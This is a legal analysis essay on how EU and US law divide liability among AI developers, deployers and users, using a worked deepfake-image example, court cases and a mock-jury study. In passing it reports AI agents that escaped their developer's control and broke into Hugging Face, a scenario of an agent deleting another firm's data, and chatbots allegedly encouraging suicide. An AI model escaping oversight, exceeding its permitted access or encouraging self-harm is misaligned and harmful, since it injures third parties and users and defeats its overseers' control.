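Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a framework that compares AI systems to animals. Owners are responsible for Pomeranians and pit bulls, with closer regulation for pit bulls. The framework largely tolerates foxes, such as an open-source language model that thousands of people have copied and changed, unless the creator shared a malicious model or was extremely careless. Wolves are ownerless, high-risk agents, and the framework recommends rules that keep them away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also suggests digital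 "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions, compensation funds, and perhaps a legal status like a corporation's for agents that nobody can trace to a human.

This approach is attractive mainly because a victim can identify the defendant without reconstructing how the system was made. Its weak point is the meaning of "owner". Harvard Magazine describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July as one version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI is known to have built and run them. They had escaped OpenAI's control, but an owner whose dog slips its lead is still the owner. If losing control ended ownership, the least careful companies would find it easiest to escape liability.

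Some research on autonomy also suggests that true wolves are rare or do not yet exist. The RBC-Ukraine news report *Хто винен у помилках ШІ* describes a study that applied six criteria for responsible autonomy to the systems in two safety incidents of 2026. The systems failed at least three criteria because people had set their goals and rules and could change or cancel them.

Applied to D and the image, the two proposals would probably give these answers:

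| What happened | Hilbert's layers | Animal owners |
|---|---|---|
| C asks B's app for the image, and B has no filter | Mostly C, then B for the missing filter, and A if it knew that its model did this readily | B, as owner of the app, alongside C |
| C spends hours getting past a good filter | Almost entirely C | C, although a strict rule for owners would also bind B |
| C runs a free copy of A's model at home | C, and A if the misuse was foreseeable when it released the model | C, if C counts as the owner, and A only for malice or extreme carelessness |
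| C asks for a beach picture and gets a nude | B and A, according to what each could have foreseen | B |

The animal comparison has no obvious place for A. A dog's owner is responsible for its bites, and usually nobody sues the breeder. That is reasonable for dogs, because owners can prevent most bites through training and supervision, but an app company may be unable to correct a fault in a model it didn't train. The comparison also treats the system as something that misbehaves on its own, whereas C's request is more like setting a borrowed dog on somebody.

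The two proposals are more useful together. D needs a defendant who is easy to find, and B is easy to find whether or not anybody can explain the model. B and A could then divide the loss between themselves, using something like Hilbert's questions and records that D would never see. How they divided it would still affect what they did next. In the worked case, A's filter would become the only stable outcome once B could recover more than 70 per cent of the loss from A.

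## How does European law divide responsibility?

The EU divides responsibility through two sets of rules. The AI Act gives each party in the supply chain duties before any harm occurs, and public authorities enforce them. The revised Product Liability Directive determines which companies must compensate an injured person afterwards. For losses that neither covers, victims depend on data protection law and national law.

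### Duties under the AI Act

| Party | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | Document the model, give companies that build on it the information they need, respect copyright, and publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (Article 55) | All of the above, plus adversarial testing, reducing large-scale risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity | The same dates |
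| Provider of a high-risk system (Article 16) | Manage risks, use suitable data, enable logging and human oversight, assess conformity before sale, and correct faults | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |
| Deployer of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it becomes dangerous | The same dates as for the provider |

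The 2026 Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have begun in August 2026 and August 2027. It also gave providers of generative systems already on the market more time to start marking their output as AI-generated. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

Whether A has any duties under Article 53 depends on the size of its model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times higher, so A would probably have no duties under Article 55. If A published the model's weights under a free and open-source licence, it would also be exempt from the two documentation duties in Article 53, but not from those on copyright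 and training data.

B's image editor is not a high-risk system, a category that covers safety parts of regulated products and eight sensitive areas, including recruitment, education and policing. B therefore has only lighter duties, mainly to respect the bans in Article 5 and to mark its images as AI-generated. The mark may help D prove that the image is fake, but it doesn't stop anyone from making the image.

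### When a customer becomes the provider

A deployer normally has fewer duties than a provider, but under Article 25 it can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk. It need not change any code, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system, and if it affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose.
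3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Suppose B's app can also analyse video, and a recruitment agency uses it to rank job applicants from recorded interviews. B never offered the app for this purpose. The third rule makes the agency the provider of a high-risk system, so once the postponed rules apply, it has to manage the risks, prepare the technical documentation and assess conformity before ranking anyone. Read literally, the rule would apply even if the agency only typed a new instruction.

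B is then no longer the provider of that system. It must still cooperate closely with the agency, supply the necessary information, and give the technical access and help that the agency can reasonably expect. But B does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its app into a high-risk system. Such a clause can therefore leave the agency with all the provider's duties but no right to B's documents.

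It makes sense to put the agency first, since only the agency knows that it is ranking applicants. But it can't test training data it has never seen. Wang and colleagues observe that a company can adapt a general-purpose model without knowing how its developer built it, and the developer may not know about the adaptation. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, and A must still inform companies that build on its model, regardless of B's terms. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that requiring providers to disclose information still doesn't solve the problem of fragmented responsibility. They think the Act works best when a system changes little after release and each party has a clear role.

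Article 25 does not cover changes to a general-purpose model itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies one becomes a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its obligations as a provider then cover only the modification. B could retrain A's model on a few thousand photographs and stay far below that limit.

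### Fines for providers but no damages for victims

Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine only providers of general-purpose models, which in the example means A. The Commission must show that A intentionally or negligently broke its duties, withheld information or gave misleading answers, refused access for an evaluation, or ignored an order to correct a problem. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under Article 99, national authorities can generally fine providers and deployers of high-risk systems up to the same maximum.

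None of this money goes to D. Under the Act, D can complain to an authority, and B can complain to the AI Office if A breaks its duties, but neither can claim damages under it. A regional court in Munich declined to apply the Act for this reason in a case about Google's search summaries, noting that the Act offers only a complaint to the supervisory authority and leaves other legal remedies untouched (LG München I, 2026).

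A breach may still help D in a claim under national law. In Germany, for example, a person who breaks a statute intended to protect others is liable for the resulting loss. Article 5's ban on sexual images looks like such a statute, but the courts have not settled which parts of the Act qualify.

### What the new Product Liability Directive changes

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

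Software now expressly counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on a remote server, so B's app is a product and B is its manufacturer. D's image is not a product, because the Directive excludes information such as the content of media files. D has to show that the app was unsafe, and showing that the picture is offensive is not enough.

A's model is a component of the app. If the model was defective and made the app defective, A is also liable, unless A can show that the defect was due to B's design or B's instructions to A. When both are liable, D can claim the whole loss from either. B cannot reduce D's claim by pointing out that C also contributed to the loss, but B may try to recover money from C later.

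Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also becomes a manufacturer. This resembles Article 25 of the AI Act, except that the original company remains liable for defects in what it supplied. The modifier isn't liable for defects unrelated to its change.

The rules on updates matter most for an app like B's. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. That defence now fails if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including a faulty update or the lack of an update needed for safety. If B launches the app in 2027 with a working filter and a new version of A's model breaks the filter in 2028, B can't defend itself by showing that the filter worked at launch. If B launched the app before December 2026, the older rules apply,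 but a later substantial modification by B should count as a new release.

The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If B builds such a model into a paid app, B is liable for its defects, not the volunteer who wrote it. The exemption ends if the developer charges for the software, or takes users' personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. The rule is less clear when a company gives a model away to attract customers for its other services. If A did this, D would argue that the release was commercial, and the case could depend on that question if C used a free copy at home.

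### How D could prove a defect

D has no access to B's filter or A's test results. Under the Directive, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence once D has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

The court must presume that the app was defective if B refuses to disclose the evidence, if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, or if the app broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. It must presume causation if the app was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, D may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. B can rebut any of these presumptions.

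The beach picture fits these rules well, because an app that returns a nude when C asks for D on a beach has arguably malfunctioned in an obvious way. When C asks for the nude, the app has done what its user wanted, and B will argue that a user's abuse does not make a tool defective. D can answer that lawmakers banned general image tools without reasonable safeguards because such abuse was foreseeable, so a missing filter breaches a mandatory safety requirement. B might reply that the ban protects dignity and not health. D seems to have the better argument, since psychological harm is an obvious consequence of such images, but no court has decided the point.

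D's position also depends on where D lives. The Directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states must have in place by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's Product Liability Act of 1989. If a government misses the deadline, D generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. But courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and D might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

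### Which of D's losses the Directive leaves out

The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised. Suppose D proves a defect and has lost €60,000 in total:

| D's loss | Amount | Does the Directive cover it? |
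|---|---|---|
| Therapy for depression that a doctor has diagnosed | €6,000 | Yes |
| Earnings lost during the illness | €9,000 | Yes |
| Suffering caused by the illness | €10,000 | Only if national law compensates such suffering |
| A contract that D lost because a client saw the image | €15,000 | No |
| Humiliation and loss of privacy | €20,000 | No |

D can recover €15,000, or €25,000 in a country that compensates suffering. If D is deeply distressed but never becomes ill, D can recover nothing under the Directive. The Directive also excludes claims for pure financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination, though victims can still use other laws. By contrast, if a fault in B's app corrupted C's holiday photographs, C could claim the cost of restoring them.

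The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fills part of this gap. A sexual image of a recognisable person is personal data, and Article 82 lets people claim compensation from a company whose breach of the Regulation causes them non-material harm. D would have to show that B processed the photograph unlawfully and that this caused D distress. C may be exempt if the use was purely personal, but the exemption does not cover a company that supplies the means of processing the data.

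The EU's Court of Justice strengthened such claims in December 2025 in a case about Russmedia, a Romanian company whose website carried an advertisement falsely offering a woman's sexual services. The judges held that the company was jointly responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, even though an anonymous user had placed the advertisement. The case concerned publication, so B could argue that the ruling doesn't cover giving C a private file.

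### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, on the same day as the product liability reform. It would have applied to fault-based claims for any kind of loss that national law compensates. Its two main provisions would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing harm, and to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output.

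The benefit to D would have been smaller than it sounds. The disclosure rule would not have applied because B's app is not high-risk. The presumption would have applied only if the court thought it excessively difficult for D to prove the link, and D would still have had to prove that B was at fault. But it might have helped D to recover the €35,000 that the Product Liability Directive excludes, if national law compensates those losses. It would also have helped people refused a job or loan by a biased system, because they usually suffer no injury or property damage.

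In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and national governments. Critics thought the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered enough, and that a third set of rules would burden companies. Supporters, including Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on it, wanted to avoid 27 different national approaches. The Commission said it would consider another proposal or a different approach. For now, national courts decide when a company is at fault for what its AI system produces.

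### Google and its search summaries

A German case shows how far national law can go without an AI-specific statute. Two Munich publishers found that when someone searched for one of their names with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview, a summary above the search results, answered "Yes" and described dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word, and the summary had confused the publishers with unrelated companies.

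The publishers complained to Google on 2 February 2026 and went to court. Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it was liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. On 28 May LG München I rejected that defence and held Google directly responsible, for several reasons:

- The summary evaluated the sources in its own words and structure, and even advised readers what to do.
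- It contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Google alone controlled the AI feature and its algorithms, and could have compared the summary with its sources.
- People can use a search engine without such summaries, so the reasons for protecting ordinary search results did not apply.
- The victims could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims.

The court also held that Google could not claim the protection for companies that store other people's content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It did not matter that readers could check the links, because the summary made sense on its own. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the judges gave AI-generated opinions little protection as free speech, calling the feature "above all an expression of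 Google's business activities".

The judgment is narrower than much of the coverage suggested. It is an interim order that Google stop repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The publishers did not ask for damages. The judges considered whether Google's duty to check a summary might begin only when somebody complains, but they did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not compared the text with its sources.

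In *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, the law firm TCI Rechtsanwälte asks how Google could prevent false statements before anybody reports them. A system that never said anything negative would be safe but useless to someone trying to find out whether an email is a fraud. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) takes the other side in *AI and Liability*, arguing that a company would be liable for errors by human writers, so excusing errors by AI would reward it for replacing them. His argument is convincing for a company that chooses to publish an answer under its own name, but it doesn't settle how much checking the company should do first.

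Google announced an appeal but reportedly settled before a higher court could rule, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026), so German courts still disagree. In June, LG Berlin II (2026) heard a perfume company's complaint that AI Overviews named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations. According to Search Engine Journal, the court regarded the summaries as a new form of search result and found no infringement. The summary had accurately repeated what other websites said, which makes the two outcomes easier to reconcile than the courts' reasoning.

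On 24 September a court in Aachen followed the Munich decision. Google's AI Mode had wrongly linked a doctor who had left his post to criminal proceedings against a different man. The doctor explained the error to Google in late August, and in mid-September Google decided to take no action. The court issued its order without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

The Munich reasoning fits the beach picture best, because the app added nudity that neither C nor D asked for. But Google both built its AI feature and offered it to the public, whereas here A controls the model and B controls the app. B is the more obvious defendant, because it presents the result to its customers and could add its own filter even if it can't change the model. D might also sue A, but A has no direct contact with C or D.

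The reasoning is less helpful when C deliberately requests the image. In a copyright case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held the operator responsible for its model's output but accepted that control can pass to a user who provokes that output (*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). B would say that C provoked the image.

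Even if D won on the Munich reasoning, the immediate result would be an order for B to stop, which German courts grant without proof of fault. Any fine for breaking the order would go to the state. To get damages under the same part of German law, D would have to show that B acted intentionally or negligently.

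## How does United States law divide responsibility?

No federal statute in the United States assigns liability for harm caused by AI systems. Victims sue mostly under state law, for negligence, defective products or breaches of consumer protection law, and ask judges to apply rules that are older than the technology. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article by the free-speech group FIRE, mentions a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Few have got far, and most of the useful rulings decide only whether a case may go ahead, which is a much lower standard than proving it.

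### Product or expression?

Megan Garcia brought one of the first of these cases in October 2024, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a role-play service. She sued the company that runs it, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google and later returned there.

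Strict product liability applies only to products, and some older court decisions hold that words are not products. Two mushroom collectors who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit rejected their claim against the publisher, holding that product liability covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. Another appeals court used similar reasoning when a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide.

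In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway nevertheless let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product insofar as the alleged defects were in the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, and not in the ideas its chatbots expressed. This distinction works for an image app, because B's missing filter is a design choice whatever the picture shows. It is harder to apply to a chatbot's conversation. If a company trains a model to be agreeable, and the model agrees with a user that he should die, the design fault cannot be separated from the harmful words.

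Judge Conway also let claims against Google continue, on the theory that Google had helped build its models into Character.AI and could be liable as a component maker. This is about as close as an American court has come to A's position. A company that only licensed its model and did not help build the app would have a better defence.

The other dispute is whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits these claims. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has treated an award of damages for speech as government action that the amendment restrains. Judge Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Her order left the question open, though some press accounts, including a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished in October 2026, describe it as a ruling that the output was unprotected.

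FIRE argues that broad liability would stop chatbots from giving useful answers. A newspaper can check every sentence before printing it, but a developer cannot check every reply, so the developer would block whole subjects, perhaps including which chemicals are safe for cleaning a bathroom. This argument is strongest when a user asks for information, and FIRE accepts that a chatbot acting as a companion or an agent may raise different issues. The mushroom case is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because the publisher had not written the book, while a company whose model composes each reply seems closer to the author.

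OpenAI has raised both defences in a Florida federal court, against suits by families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argued in October that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. One widow replied that the First Amendment cannot shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

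### Does Section 230 apply to what a model writes?

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a forum member defamed someone, that person could sue the member but not the forum.

When a user types a request to a chatbot, the company's model writes the reply. The statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing content as a provider of it, so the company would struggle to argue that the reply came entirely from someone else. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in 2023, during the Supreme Court's hearing of *Gonzalez v. Google*. A company has a better argument when its system repeats what a website says, as a search engine's extracts do. The Munich court rejected a comparable defence for Google's summaries under European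 law, but no American appeals court has settled the point, and the Times article describes it as an open question.

Whether D can win damages probably depends on which company D sues. B's app made the image, so Section 230 should give B little protection. A social network where C posted the image would have a strong defence against damages, although the Take It Down Act would still require it to remove the image on request.

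### The cases against OpenAI

The defendants agreed on 7 January 2026 to settle Garcia's case before it reached a jury, and the court dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Other families settled with the same defendants. Judge Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's view, which other courts may follow or ignore.

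*Raine v. OpenAI* may go further. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that a California court is now handling the suit together with eleven others. Four of the other suits rely partly on "negligence per se", under which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. The statute they cite makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. The families will have to explain who acted deliberately, since nobody at OpenAI wrote the messages. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted in the Times article, warns that such cases may produce "victims without perpetrators".

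Another pair of suits concerns a victim who, like D, never used the system. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His mother's estate is suing in state court and his own in federal court. OpenAI asked for the federal case to be dismissed as a duplicate. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because a model that encourages users to harm themselves does not necessarily encourage them to harm others. The two estates will therefore have to prove different defects.

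State governments have instead gone to court. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and vulnerable people at risk (summarised in Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Their complaints rest on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, the wrong of endangering the public's health or safety. Florida had sued in June, and California followed in November over the Hugging Face attack.

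Consumer law avoids several of the families' problems. A state that proves OpenAI misled the public about safety does not have to show that ChatGPT is a product or that it caused a particular death, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising. But the civil penalties would go to the states, and a bereaved family would still have to file its own suit. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that nobody has yet proved the allegations in court.

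The states also want judges to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That would be a capability threshold enforced by a court. But as The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* describes the demand, a judge would have to decide what counts as alignment, and there is no agreed test for that.

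### A software vendor as the employer's agent

The clearest American ruling on a company in the middle of the chain comes from discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, one before 2 a.m. and less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, which was not the employer for any of these jobs.

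Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include the employer's agents. In July 2024, in Mobley v. Workday, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent because its customers had allegedly let it decide which applicants to reject and which to recommend, a traditional part of hiring. A company that sells a spreadsheet does not become an agent when an employer sorts applicants with it, because the employer still applies the criteria. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue his age claim on behalf of other rejected applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

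Vicarious liability holds a principal responsible for its agent's acts, but *Mobley v. Workday* exposes the agent itself to liability, so an applicant can sue one vendor instead of many employers. The reasoning depends on statutes that mention agents, and it would not obviously cover a developer that supplied a general-purpose model to the vendor.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

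Colorado has gone further than any other state in specifying how developers and deployers should share responsibility. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026, replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. From 1 January 2027, it applies to automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Section 6-1-1707 governs suits for unlawful discrimination.

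| What section 6-1-1707 provides | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| Fault is "allocated among deployers and developers based on their relative fault for the violation" | The court compares the conduct of the two companies |
| A developer is liable only for uses "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for by the developer" | A customer that repurposes a tool answers for the result |
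| The section does not "create joint and several liability, except to the extent permitted under existing law" | A victim can't use this section to collect one company's share from the other |
| It does not assign a share to the claimant unless existing law already does | Neither company gains a new way to blame the applicant |
| A contract that shifts a company's liability for its own discrimination is "contrary to public policy and void" | A large vendor can't make a small customer absorb the vendor's fault |

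The recruitment agency used B's app to rank job applicants from video interviews. If a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the agency 70 per cent at fault and B 30 per cent, B owes $30,000, but only if the agency's use was on the statute's list. If B sold the app purely for editing pictures, B owes nothing. If B's staff set up the ranking feature, however, B owes its share because the list covers uses that the developer "configured".

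The list does not include foreseeability. B could know that agencies were using its app to rank applicants and still avoid responsibility under this section, provided that it never intended or supported the practice. The EU's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse is stricter. A model developer can avoid responsibility more easily. According to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026), the Act excludes general-purpose language models that nobody has configured or marketed for consequential decisions, if their usage policies forbid that use.

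The Act dropped the 2024 law's duties to take reasonable care, run a risk management programme and assess a system's impact. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* suggests that the liability provisions may lead companies to keep these measures. That is plausible, since a company that tested its tool for bias can more easily argue for a smaller share of fault. The incentive will depend on how many people sue, because the Act creates no new private right to do so. Only the attorney general can enforce its rules on notices and human review, usually after giving the company 60 days to correct a violation.

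### How the same loss divides in different states

Outside Colorado's discrimination rule, each state's general law determines how to split a loss. States decide separately whether victims who were partly at fault lose some or all of their compensation, and whether a defendant who can pay must cover the share of one who can't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out the main doctrines and the states that illustrate them.

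In one version of the beach picture example, C posts the resulting nude without looking at it. D sues for negligence, but C has no money. A jury puts D's loss at $100,000, half of it financial. It finds C 60 per cent at fault, B 20 per cent and A 10 per cent, and harshly assigns D the remaining 10 per cent for putting the original photograph online.

| State | Rule | What D collects from A and B |
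|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Each defendant owes only its own share | $30,000 |
| Texas | A defendant owes more than its share only if it is over 50 per cent at fault | $30,000 |
| California | Defendants are jointly liable for financial losses, but not for suffering | $60,000 |
| Maryland | Any fault on the victim's part bars the claim | Nothing |

Maryland holds defendants jointly liable, so if the jury had found D blameless and moved those 10 points to C, D could have collected the whole $100,000 from B. A small change in one percentage can therefore greatly change how much a plaintiff recovers.

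Thresholds also make it matter whose fault a court adds together. In Pennsylvania, a defendant becomes liable for the whole loss at 60 per cent of the fault. In one case, a jury assigned 19 per cent to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court combined them to 64 per cent, making the employer liable for the whole loss. If a company replaces the employee with an AI system, a court cannot assign a share to the software, so jurors who blame the software have to assign that blame to someone else.

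### Where mock jurors put the blame

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a preregistered experiment, published in November 2026, with 199 university graduates in the United States. Each played a juror in two of four invented cases involving a $100,000 loss. The same company had developed and deployed the AI system, so the experiment did not test how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer.

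| Case | Did the AI company contribute? | Judgments that blamed the AI system itself |
|---|---|---|
| A fan clones an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses a recording to fake her kidnapping | No | 15.6% |
| A man with kidney disease ignores an AI system's warning and follows a friend's advice to fast | No | 9.5% |
| An editor uploads an unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reveals passages to strangers | Yes | 39.6% |
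| An AI agent asked to speed up a restaurant's website deletes another firm's data | Yes | 37.1% |

The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI system. Then the researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person, and they divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault a last time while an on-screen calculator showed the result.

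In the first round, 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, they gave a noticeable part of it to the user, the victim or both in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the system. One participant first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. Without the system, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. Under comparative fault, that change would cost the victim $15,000.

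The figure of 71, or 73 per cent, assumes that the company should absorb all of the system's share. If that share is instead divided among the others in proportion to their existing shares, some of it goes to the victim and the user even though jurors' opinions haven't changed. Jurors shifted more blame to them than this in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 per cent. The 27 per cent figure is better evidence that jurors favoured the company, while the 73 per cent figure is a better guide to what the victim loses.

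In the kidnapping and diet cases, where the company had done nothing to cause the harm, participants assigned it no fault in 93 of the 106 second-round judgments used to test joint liability, so they were not simply blaming whoever had money. They could be hard on victims, assigning an average of 64 per cent of the fault to the man who fasted and 41 per cent to the owner of the deleted data.

All-or-nothing rules rarely led jurors to adjust the facts, although the researchers had expected this too. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the threshold at which a rule took effect, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had learned only proportional rules. In 58 judgments, participants had assigned the company no fault before learning the rule of joint and several liability, and in only two of these did they then assign it some. Participants who crossed a threshold tended to offer a new argument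 about the facts or no explanation. One raised the company's share of fault from 10 per cent to exactly the 51 per cent needed to make it pay for everything, citing an assurance about data safety that was not in the case.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault. The evidence supports this only in part. The study collected about 60 judgments for each rule, and for the 51 per cent rule the data are compatible with an effect of almost 15 percentage points. Participants read a paragraph and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear lawyers and argue with each other. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study of real verdicts by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 per cent of the fault in states where that ended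 the claim. That study was observational, so differences between the states may explain the result.

Joint liability also would not help victims when blame shifts to them. The victim's share of the blame rose noticeably in 40 of the 97 judgments, and in Maryland even one percentage point of fault would bar a negligence claim.

### Congress and the states

Federal law can override state law (preemption), but the federal government has so far put pressure on state AI laws without overriding them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump's executive order on a national AI framework told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Second Take On AI Regulation* notes that the order singled out Colorado's 2024 law for its ban on "algorithmic discrimination".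 An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but this one may have encouraged Colorado to rewrite its law. The rewritten law did not satisfy the Federal Trade Commission, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

Claims like Raine's, and the eight states' main claims, are less exposed to this pressure because they rest on general rules that also apply to cars and medicines. An attack on laws written specifically for AI would not affect these claims, although Congress could displace them with a sufficiently broad statute.

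A bill now before Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would do nearly the opposite. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. States could keep stronger rules.

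The bill would settle the product question, but no statute can settle the First Amendment question. The bill would help D more than the EU's Product Liability Directive does, because the bill's definition of harm includes reputational injury and psychological anguish without requiring a diagnosed illness. D would still have to show that B's lack of a filter was a defect and led to the image.

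## Who answers when a user deliberately does what is prohibited?

C knew that D had not agreed to the image, so C is responsible on any theory of blame. A and B will argue that C alone is responsible, because C chose to do something forbidden and neither company asked for it.

### What the law can do to C

In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create a sexual image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one, so C could be guilty without showing the image to anyone. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise such images by June 2027, but only if the maker publishes them and serious harm is likely. The American Take It Down Act also covers only publication. The law would be harsher if D were a child. UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images* reports that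 making such images of children is a crime in Britain even when an AI system generates them.

The injured person can also sue the user for damages and, since the user acted on purpose, does not have to prove carelessness. But the user may be hard to identify or have little money, so the injured person's lawyer will consider suing the deployer and the developer too.

### When does C's choice relieve A and B?

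An intervening cause is an event that comes between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. Some intervening causes end the defendant's responsibility, and a deliberate crime is the usual example. If a builder spills nails on a road and a stranger stabs somebody with one, the builder is not liable for the stabbing, because the risk the builder should have guarded against was punctured tyres.

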